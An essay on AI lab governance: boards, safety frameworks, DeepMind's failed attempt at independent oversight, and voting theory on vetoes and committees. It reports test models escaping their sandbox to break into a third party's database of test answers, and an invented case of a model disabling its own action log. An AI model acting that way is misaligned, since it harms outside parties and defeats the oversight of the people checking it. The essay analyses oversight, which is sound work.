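# Who should supervise the ethics of an AI lab's systems: boards, ethics review and internal dissent

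## What it means to supervise an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, systems that can write, program, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Only a few such companies exist, so a few people inside them decide what the strongest AI systems will be able to do and who will get to use them, often before anyone outside has seen them. Supervising a lab's ethics means overseeing those decisions in some recognised role. The supervisor might be the board of directors, a staff committee, a trust, a panel of outsiders or, by default, the scientist or executive who made the decision.

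### What a lab decides, and who decides it

Release gets the most attention, but it comes late in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides that life into three stages. In the research stage, the lab trains and tests the model inside sealed computing environments. In internal deployment, the lab's employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the lab get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A lab also has to decide, at the start of this sequence, whether to begin or continue a training run and, at the end, which customers may buy the model.

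A decision about training can delay a lab's work and use up computing power, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, models that the company was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database holding the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Soon afterwards OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the top danger level for cyberattack in the company's own rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. The pause was the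 first time OpenAI had halted any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI did not say in the announcement who had ordered the pause. To judge how well the lab supervises itself, an outsider would need to know whether the chief executive acted alone, took advice or gave way to the board.

Staff use of AI models can harm people outside the lab, even though it resembles the in-house testing that carmakers and software firms do all the time. In the Hugging Face break-in, no member of the public had access to the models involved, but another company still suffered. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the break-in to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were not passengers.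 Labs also use their current models to build the next ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. A flawed model used by staff could therefore do slower harm by spoiling the research meant to catch its flaws.

Besides releasing or withholding a model, a lab can usually delay it, restrict it to vetted customers, or ship a weaker version. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June. Sales raise separate problems, because a model that is harmless in one customer's hands may not be in another's. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of Project Maven, Google's collaboration with the US Department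 of Defense.

The chief executive has the final say on most of these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions on whether to deploy a model, after hearing from an internal advisory group. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive shares the final say with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy and also reviews major contracts, though only for consistency with it. So at both companies the person responsible for revenue also makes the main safety decision, and the practical question about any other supervisor is how it can affect that decision.

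### The bodies and rules around the chief executive

The board of directors has final legal authority over a company, including the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. It sets priorities and oversees risk. But a board can be the last to learn of a problem, because many directors work part-time and depend on management for information. Schuett and colleagues point out both limits and therefore think a board needs an independent ally inside the company.

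In an ordinary company, the directors work for the shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), the version of this duty that matters most for American companies, requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit written into its founding certificate.

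In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), a dispute over a financing deal at MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), the court held that directors of such a company who approve a change of control do not have to get the most money for stockholders. The court also found that the stockholders who sued had not pleaded enough to overcome the statute's safe harbor for directors. Although the case did not involve AI, it suggests that a lab's board could turn down a profitable release on grounds of public benefit without much fear of its shareholders. The same latitude would probably cover a board that approved the release, since a duty to balance interests does not settle which one should prevail.

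Some labs add a nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders that controls the company to serve a mission. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, have separate boards but the same chair, Bret Taylor. Sharing a chair helps information reach the Foundation, but it also means that Taylor supervises a company whose board he leads.

A lab's written rules are in its safety framework, a published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison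 by the evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight among the frameworks' shared features.

OpenAI's framework shows how such rules work. It has two thresholds for cyberattack. A model reaches "High" if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI committed to halting further development of any model that reached this threshold until it had specified safeguards to match. When Astra came near the Critical threshold in August 2026, the company paused a good deal of work, but some Astra training and evaluation continued under the stricter controls, and OpenAI said it would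 revise the framework. That may have been a sensible response, but OpenAI was interpreting its own commitment just as that commitment began to restrict its work.

Anthropic has rewritten its promise more openly. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Even if that argument is persuasive, the company is making it about its own commitments, so the framework needs a supervisor as much as the models do. Under the current text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

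### Four powers

A supervisor may have any of four powers: to know what is happening, to advise on it, to block it, and to appoint or dismiss the people who decide. Job titles don't reliably show which of these powers a body has.

In an invented case, a lab plans to release a model called Heron on the first of the month, a week ahead of a rival's launch. Testers asked Heron to tidy a company's servers in 40 trials, and in 3 of them it switched off the log that records its own actions. The testers want six weeks to find out why. The chief executive believes an automatic monitor will catch the behaviour and wants to keep the release date. The lab has an oversight committee of five people.

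A committee with no powers learns about Heron from the press release. If it gains the power to know, it receives the full test report ten days before launch. Heron still launches on the first with only the monitor, but the chief executive now has to expect questions from five people who have read about the three trials, and cannot claim afterwards that nobody saw the problem coming.

Next the committee gains the power to advise. It recommends the six weeks or, failing that, a release in which Heron has no server access at all. The chief executive keeps the date but limits server access to large business customers. The release is somewhat safer, but the chief executive decided how much influence the committee had.

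With the power to block, the committee holds Heron back. If the testers then discover that the model had learned to hide its mistakes, the delay has spared customers a great deal of damage. But they may find only a quirk of the test set-up, in which case the block was a mistake and the lab has lost customers to its rival for no benefit. The chief executive can also get around a block, say by calling the launch a "preview" that falls outside the committee's remit, or by waiting until two members' terms run out and choosing friendlier replacements.

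The power to appoint and dismiss closes off the second of those routes if the chief executive no longer controls who sits on the committee. If the committee can also dismiss the chief executive, the quarrel may never happen, because an executive who knows this will probably include the six weeks in the plan from the start. But dismissal is a clumsy tool without the power to block, because the committee would have to either remove the head of the company over one launch or let the launch go ahead.

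Real oversight bodies don't always gain powers in the order that Heron's committee did. A body may be able to block a decision without having the right to find out what it involves, in which case it signs off on a one-page summary that lists no significant issues. OpenAI's internal advisory group can make recommendations but cannot hold up a decision by withholding its view. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, and the board can reverse the outcome. At Anthropic, the board and the trust normally receive the risk assessment only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other developers' models already create much of the same risk.

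A supervisor's powers also change over time. In April 2026, Anthropic formally guaranteed the trust regular briefings, let it request outside reviews of risk reports, and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Nearly all of this expands the trust's access to information, but none of it lets the trust stop a release.

### Safety questions and ethics questions

In their frameworks, labs use "safety" narrowly, to mean whether a system will cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy likewise deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social effects. Many serious questions fall below that threshold, including whether a lab should sell to an army or help a government watch its citizens, what it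 should do about users who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, and whether it may show them advertisements while they do.

People who are competent to answer one kind of question are not necessarily competent to answer the other. Suppose a police force wants to use a model that is already on sale to search years of street-camera footage for particular faces. The lab sends the contract to its safety reviewers, who are virologists, security engineers and specialists in testing models. They rerun their tests, get the same scores as before, and approve. They are right that the model has not become better at designing a virus, but nobody has considered whom the police will look for, whether a judge must agree first, or what happens to a person whom the system wrongly matches.

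A panel of a human rights lawyer, a philosopher and a retired judge would have raised all of that within the hour. But the same panel could not tell from the Heron file whether 3 trials in 40 is a pattern or noise, whether the test resembled real use, or whether the monitor would work.

The lab partly chooses where the boundary lies, and that choice can change. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to other company policies. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. In it, "harmful manipulation", including election interference, counts as a systemic risk alongside cyberattack and weapons. The document also uses a much lower bar for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Manipulation was therefore a safety matter again, but there was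 not yet the kind of test for it that safety reviewers know how to run. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

Some decisions involve both ethics and catastrophic risk. A military partnership raises the ethical question of whom a company should serve, and Schuett and colleagues also treat it as a possible source of catastrophe if it leads to AI in nuclear weapons. A lab that sends such a contract to only one kind of reviewer will have only one of these issues properly reviewed.

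### Three tests for a supervisor

Boards, trusts, committees and individual employees have little in common, but the same three questions apply to each: does the supervisor see the evidence, can it act on that evidence, and does it lose anything by acting?

Supervisors can see the evidence only if they get the test results themselves, early enough to influence the decision, and know how to interpret them. To act on it, they need to be able to change the outcome when the chief executive disagrees, so the powers to block and to dismiss matter much more than the power to advise.

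The third test concerns incentives, which a charter cannot fix by granting powers. An executive who stops a release may lose market share and personal wealth, an employee may lose a job, and an outside evaluator may lose the next contract. Anthropic's rules for choosing external reviewers are meant to address this. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the individuals involved must have no close personal ties to anyone there, and the reviewer's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But a supervisor who bears none of the burden of restrictions may be too quick to refuse. OpenAI, for example, reported that its stricter security in the summer of 2026 brought great cost and delays to research.

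Few candidates pass all three tests. A professor on an outside panel risks little by objecting, but sees only what the company chooses to show and usually can't do more than advise. A part-time director has the legal power to act, but gets the evidence second-hand. The chief executive and the chief scientist see nearly everything and can stop nearly anything, but they also have the most money, reputation and years of work at stake.

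## Should the scientist in charge be trusted? DeepMind's failed attempt to bind itself

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, tried for years to place the lab under a board that neither he nor its owner, Google, could control. After the attempt failed, he came to think that a scientist with influence inside the company was a better safeguard than the board would have been. He later held that kind of position himself, so his career is a test of the idea.

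Much of the inside story comes from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. That is unusual access to the head of a lab, but it makes Hassabis the main source on his own conduct.

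### The conditions of the sale

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system roughly as capable as a person across all intellectual work. Within a few years the lab was struggling to raise enough money. Mallaby reports that Facebook offered more than Google, and that Elon Musk, a DeepMind investor, also tried to buy the lab. In 2014 Hassabis sold to Google for around $650 million, largely because Google could promise him the computing power he wanted.

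DeepMind had other bidders, so it could set terms for Google, including two on safety. Google would not use the technology for military purposes, and an independent committee would oversee the deployment of any AGI, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby.

The two companies also reportedly signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The public account is second-hand, from a 2019 magazine profile whose details were relayed in 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. Under the agreement, Google could not unilaterally take control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and an Ethics Board would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind created, whenever that happened. The board's membership was secret, though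 all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

It is doubtful that this gave DeepMind the solid legal backing that the profile's unnamed source described. The board's authority would begin only with AGI, a term with no agreed definition, and a lab could build and sell many powerful systems before anyone admitted to having reached it. If the rumour about the founders was right, the agreement also restrained Google far more than it restrained DeepMind. The founders then spent several years asking for more protection, which is hard to explain if what they had was already so strong.

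### The board that never sat

The first real attempt at oversight was a meeting in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. DeepMind's leaders laid out their plans to a group that included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. That December both men were among the backers of a new rival lab, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith and believed they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

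This group broke down because of its membership, before anyone had asked it to stop anything or make another hard decision. In 2015, the outsiders who knew enough about advanced AI to question DeepMind, and had enough standing for Google to listen, were also the people most likely to fund a competitor. An academic with no money to invest would have been a safer choice, but easier for Google's executives to ignore.

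The founders then went further and tried to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company", which would serve the world at large and not just its owner. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), they looked at a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Under one proposal, a board of nine would have governed the lab, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independents.

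The proposed board would have had nine members, so a majority needed five votes. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, the side that persuaded two of the three independents would win. If they agreed, their six votes would defeat the independents. The board would therefore have protected the public when the lab and its owner disagreed, but not when they made a mistake together.

Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards the plan, despite his part in OpenAI. The sum was large for one person and made an independent DeepMind easier to take seriously, but it was small compared with what frontier research came to cost. According to TBPN Digest, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since had to take on tens of billions of dollars in spending on computing power, and potentially hundreds of billions.

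Google refused, probably because DeepMind's founders were asking it to keep funding a lab it had bought while accepting a board that could outvote it six to three. AI was also becoming central to Google's own business, which made the lab more valuable every year and its independence harder to grant. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Pichai, who was thinking about nearer-term products. Google's two founders took the long-term prospects of AI more seriously, but by then they were not active enough in the company to change the outcome. Meanwhile, Google was absorbing parts of DeepMind, including its health business, whose outside review panel did not continue after the move.

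In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the effort to win more autonomy was over. An ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, but senior Google executives would hold most of the seats. Under the abandoned plan, Alphabet would have had a third of the votes on a board of nine. DeepMind's sale to Google seven years earlier had come with a promise of independent oversight.

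### Hassabis's argument for a seat at the table

Hassabis could have concluded that he had asked too late or too timidly. Instead, as Mallaby reports it, he decided that he had been asking for the wrong thing. His reasoning amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. A board set up to restrain a lab would probably fail at the crunch, when restraint was most costly.
2. Rules written years ahead draw lines in the wrong places, because nobody can foresee what the technology will be like.
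3. Negotiating a structure that works without trust destroys the trust that already exists.
4. A scientist who is at the table when decisions are made can settle safety questions as they arise, with up-to-date knowledge.

Therefore, a scientist who cares about safety should seek influence inside the company and stop trying to bind it with formal structures.

Suleyman reached a similar conclusion. His agreement carries some weight, because he had pushed harder than the other founders for an ethics and safety board and had more reason to defend the idea. But he too later took a senior job at a large technology company, as head of AI at Microsoft, and people in such jobs have an obvious reason to value personal influence.

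The first three premises are all criticisms of formal structures. Even if they are all true, the conclusion could still be false if a scientist involved in the decisions would fail in the same circumstances as a board.

Hassabis has some evidence for the first premise. Google's outside council on AI ethics lasted little more than a week in 2019, and when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, he was back within days. The board of nine never sat, so it isn't evidence either way. The premise also overlooks the launches that an executive plans more carefully because a board could step in. The pressures that make a board give way, such as a rival's launch or a threat by staff to leave, also affect a chief scientist. Hassabis needs a reason to think that one employee would resist them better than nine people with legal authority. His best reason is probably that the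 scientist hears about a problem months earlier, when changing course is still easy. But a lab could greatly reduce that advantage by sending its board the test results as they come in.

The second premise holds up better, as the 2014 agreement illustrates. The contract reportedly applied only once AGI existed. In August 2026 Hassabis still described AGI as "close at hand" in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to staff he wrote with Pichai. By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Had DeepMind built those models, its Ethics Board would apparently have had no say over them, because nobody was calling them AGI.

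But a rule can settle who will decide a question without settling the answer in advance. Suppose a lab has a model that can find unknown flaws in software, and a government agency wants to use it to defend hospitals but could also use it to attack other countries. Nobody in 2015 could have written a sensible rule for this case, but a board of nine could have decided it without one by reading the test results, questioning the agency and voting. The founders had been negotiating mainly over who would decide, so the second premise does little to weaken their plan, though it does count against the ban on weapons and the AGI clause.

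Outsiders can't easily judge the third premise, but it is plausible. Asking for safeguards that would work even if Google behaved badly implies that it might, and several years of such requests, with a billion dollars of outside money in the background, would strain most working relationships. Later events also fit the premise. After the talks ended, Google gave Hassabis a bigger job, and he came to describe his relationship with Pichai as the most important business relationship in AI.

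The timing of the request may have mattered more than the request, however. In 2014 DeepMind asked for safety conditions and still got its deal. Relations became strained when the founders reopened the terms with a company that already owned DeepMind. A founder could equally conclude that the structure should be settled before taking the money. Trust between two executives is also of limited use to everyone else. A scientist whose influence depends on the chief executive's goodwill has to limit how often they object, and may hold back because no crisis ever seems serious enough.

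The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, and Hassabis's career is the obvious test of that premise. Google made him chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2023, when it formed the lab by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. In the announcement, Google put him in charge of building its "most capable and responsible" general AI systems and promised that the merger would significantly accelerate its progress.

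Hassabis delivered the acceleration. He used the "strike team", a method he had brought to DeepMind from the video-game industry, in which managers suspend open-ended research at a chosen moment and move everyone onto one shared codebase with one goal. Within two and a half years of the merger, Google's Gemini models were outranking OpenAI's on benchmarks. A scientist the chief executive trusts can redirect a very large organisation.

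Occasions when he used that power to hold a model back are much harder to find. Google kept its chatbot prototypes from the public in 2022, but that was before the merger, and the worry was that their errors would damage Google's reputation as a reliable source of information. Hassabis may have quietly settled dozens of safety questions after 2023, as one would expect if the fourth premise is true. But because such decisions leave few traces, the main evidence for the premise is his own word.

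### What can go wrong with a trusted scientist

Hassabis has a stake in the result. He has written that he has been working towards AGI his whole life, and someone who has done that will want to see it finished. Mallaby quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicting that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he was still doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hassabis is also intensely competitive. When ChatGPT took off, he told Mallaby that this was war and that OpenAI had parked its tanks in his front yard.

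Hassabis's defenders could reply that a commercial stake is the most dangerous kind, and that his was weaker than most. Some people who worked with him said he often put science ahead of making money for Google, and insiders said he worked against projects that might have brought in new revenue, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*, which draws on Reuters reporting. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. If the critics were right, this counts in his favour as a supervisor, since someone willing to obstruct commercial projects for research might also obstruct them for safety.

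That reply works for decisions about products, because a scientist who would rather study proteins has little reason to rush out a chatbot. It works much less well when the decision is whether to train a more powerful model at all, because curiosity and ambition both give the scientist reason to go ahead.

People outside the company also can't check what the scientist does. If Hassabis had opposed the release of a Gemini model in 2025 and Pichai had overruled him, the public would have seen a normal launch with Hassabis's name on it. It would have seen the same launch if he had approved the model without reading the test results.

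Boards also meet in private, as Hassabis might point out, and people speak more frankly about risks when they do not expect to be quoted in a newspaper. A famous scientist is in one way more accountable than a committee, since everyone knows whom to blame. But a board normally keeps minutes and takes votes, and its members have legal duties, so a court or regulator can later find out who knew what. A scientist's private advice to a chief executive may leave no record. The independents on DeepMind's proposed board would also have given the public three witnesses from outside Google.

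The main weakness in practice is that a company can replace or overrule its scientist. On 5 August 2026 Alphabet announced that Hassabis was giving up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini and frontier research, reporting to Pichai. In their memos, Pichai and Hassabis both described Hassabis's continuing role in this work as advisory. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist and the other leading AI figure at Google, left the company the same day.

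The change came while Google was under commercial pressure. Its flagship Gemini model had missed a planned June launch, and rivals had hired away two of its best-known researchers. A source told The Indian Express that senior leaders at Google Cloud, the company's main source of AI revenue, welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment. Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* suggested that the reshuffle might settle a long-running tension between science and revenue in favour of revenue.

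*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said nobody had pushed him out, so it would be wrong to describe this as a company getting rid of its conscience. He had been handing over duties for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. He kept his access to Pichai and said he wanted time to influence how AGI turns out for the world. That may well be a better use of his time than supervising product launches. Scientists are not the only supervisors who may leave, since directors also resign and lose their seats.

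When a director leaves, though, somebody has to fill the seat, and the new director has the same powers. Hassabis could hand over his job, but not the influence that came from his fame and his history with Pichai. Kavukcuoglu may prove just as careful. He has been at the lab for 13 years, and Hassabis says that he has championed its mission from the start. But Google did not have to choose a successor for carefulness, and no independent member had a vote. The timing is also awkward for the fourth premise, whose appeal was that a scientist would be present when the hardest questions arose. Hassabis gave up operational control in the same memo in which he told staff that AGI was near.

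Competition can also change what the scientist thinks is right. The terms of the 2014 sale ruled out military uses, and Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and another executive explained the new policy in a company blog post, where they cited the global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The following week, at an international AI summit in Paris, Hassabis told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025).

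His second premise supports a serious defence. On this view, a line drawn in 2014 was in the wrong place by 2025, when armies were adopting AI whatever Google did, and refusing alone had the same drawback that Anthropic sees in pausing alone. The board of nine might not have saved the pledge either. If DeepMind's three members had followed Hassabis and voted with Alphabet's three, a motion to drop the pledge would have passed six to three, even with every independent against it. The independents could still have done some good by demanding reasons and making their objections public. But to hold Google to its promise on weapons, the board would have needed an independent majority, and the founders do not seem to have asked for one.

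Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has slipped on the military commitment, and Hassabis seems to accept a wider criticism. According to TBPN Digest, he told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an AI inventor and failing as an AI steward, though this is a paraphrase of Mallaby's recollection and the exact words are uncertain. The explanation offered is that the race, which now includes China, makes it very difficult for any one developer to slow down alone. If that is right, the scientist at the table failed in the same circumstances in which Hassabis had expected a board to fail, which suggests that no supervisor inside a single company, whether a person or a board, would have been enough. Hassabis told Axios that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was becoming harder to get.

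## One expert or a committee: when should individual judgement give way?

Hassabis's case for a seat at the table compared one informed scientist with a board of nine. Mathematicians and economists have studied the general form of that comparison since the eighteenth century. Their results often favour the group, but only if its members make different mistakes from one another. The best voting rule also depends on which mistakes do the most harm.

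### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result on majority voting in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's error makes another's no more or less likely. Under those conditions a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

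If five directors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (30.9%), exactly four (36.0%) and all five (16.8%). The vote is right more often than any one director because the directors who are right usually outvote those who are wrong.

The weak point is the assumption that voters judge independently, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". A secret ballot does not secure independence because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never speak to each other still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same evidence. If all five directors follow one briefing from management, and the briefing is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, no more often than a single director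 who follows it.

Most boards are somewhere in between. Suppose the briefing is sound in 80% of cases, and each director is right 80% of the time when it is sound but only 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each director is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of the five is now right 78.6% of the time. Even a board of a thousand would be right only about 80% of the time, because its members all rely on the same briefing. A lab with such a board would probably gain more from a second source of evidence than from any number of new directors.

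Discussion before the vote makes members more likely to make the same errors, but it also lets them share what they know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, discussion usually helps, though a forceful member can mislead the whole group.

### The unilateralist's curse

Condorcet's group takes a vote, but often there is no vote and any member can act alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a team of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

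Everyone in the story wants what is best for the world, but the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them. In the mathematical version, each of *N* people estimates the value of a project, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a project whose true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, *p* is about 16%. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is then about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five. Adding people increases this risk when anyone can act alone, but reduces it when the group decides by majority vote.

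The curse also works in reverse. If any one person can block a project, the decision falls to whoever most underestimates its value, and good projects are blocked too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example, and *The Heckler’s Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the point to a panel of readers who can each censor an article. Both forms occur in AI. If five labs hold similar models, the most optimistic lab decides when the public gets that capability, whereas a lab that lets each of five reviewers stop a release leaves the decision to the most alarmed reviewer.

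As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who are trying to serve the common good, and who could act or block alone, should become less willing to do either alone, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting or blocking. They can get there by pooling their evidence and reasoning. If they can't do that or still disagree, they can correct their own estimates by asking what it would mean to be the most optimistic person in the group. Or they can keep their opinions and let the group decide, for which the paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year.

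One objection is that sensible people should not fall for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, points out that one person's decision to publish matters only if everyone else has held back, and their silence is evidence that the person has missed something. In its model of 15 people whose impressions are 75% accurate, someone with a favourable impression who reasons this way publishes only about 15% of the time. But this requires people to reason unusually well about each other, and even then the post finds that a majority vote removes errors much faster.

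Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions already deal with much of the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

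The most serious objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might have done net harm in the past, but reply that people may remember successful rebels better than disastrous ones, and that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* responds that loyalty, deference and punishment already suppress far too much independent action. A comment on that post adds that many of the officials who kept quiet were implicated in what the papers revealed, so they were hardly basing their decision on the common good.

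That comment matters a good deal for AI labs, because an employee who wants to ship a model usually has the company's schedule and share price on their side, while one who wants to stop it may be risking a career. Colleagues' silence about a danger is therefore weaker evidence than the theory implies. The principle of conformity should restrain someone who wants to release a model over colleagues' objections more than someone who wants to raise an objection.

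### One veto or a majority

A lab can avoid unilateral action by sending each release to a panel, but it still has to decide how many objections should block a release. Suppose five independent reviewers each miss a real danger 30% of the time and object to a safe model 10% of the time.

If each of the five panel members has a veto, a dangerous model gets through only when all five miss the danger, which happens 0.2% of the time (0.3 to the fifth power). But the panel also stops 41% of safe releases, because there is only a 59% chance that none of the five will object to a safe model. Under majority rule, the panel stops only 0.9% of safe releases but misses 16.3% of dangers.

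The choice between these rules depends on how common danger is. If 5% of releases are dangerous, 1,000 releases would turn out as follows.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Safe releases stopped (of 950) | Dangerous releases missed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| One (a veto) | 389 | 0.1 |
| Two | 77 | 1.5 |
| Three (a majority) | 8 | 8.2 |

Moving from a majority to a single veto prevents about 8 misses and adds about 381 false stops. The veto is therefore better than a majority only if a miss does more than about 47 times as much harm as a false stop. If only 1% of releases were dangerous, the threshold would be about 247 times.

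For the harms in the labs' safety frameworks, 47 times the cost of a needless delay is not a high threshold. If such a delay costs a lab $100 million, the veto is worthwhile once a miss would cost more than $4.7 billion, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The veto would make no sense for a chatbot that sometimes gives rude answers.

The two-objection rule beats both of the others if a miss is between roughly 10 and 220 times as bad as a false stop. The upper limit comes from the case where one reviewer objects and the other four find nothing. The chance that the model is dangerous is then only about 1 in 220, so stopping it makes sense only if a miss would be more than 220 times as bad as a false stop.

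Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed the general version of this trade-off in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. They found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should grow more slowly than the committee. If any one member can block a release, the number required grows just as fast as the committee. With ten reviewers of the same quality, a lab using that rule would stop 65% of its safe releases.

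All these figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, and the veto's figure depends on that assumption most. If all five reviewers rely on the same set of tests, and those tests miss 30% of dangers, the committee misses 30% under any rule, and the veto's miss rate rises from 0.2% to 30%.

Reviewers may also fail to use a veto. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that juries which must be unanimous to convict can wrongly convict and wrongly acquit more often if jurors think strategically. A reviewer with a veto could similarly reason that their objection changes the outcome only if the other four have approved, so they may be the one who is wrong. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many participants under a unanimity rule did behave this way, voting for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence pointed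 to innocence.

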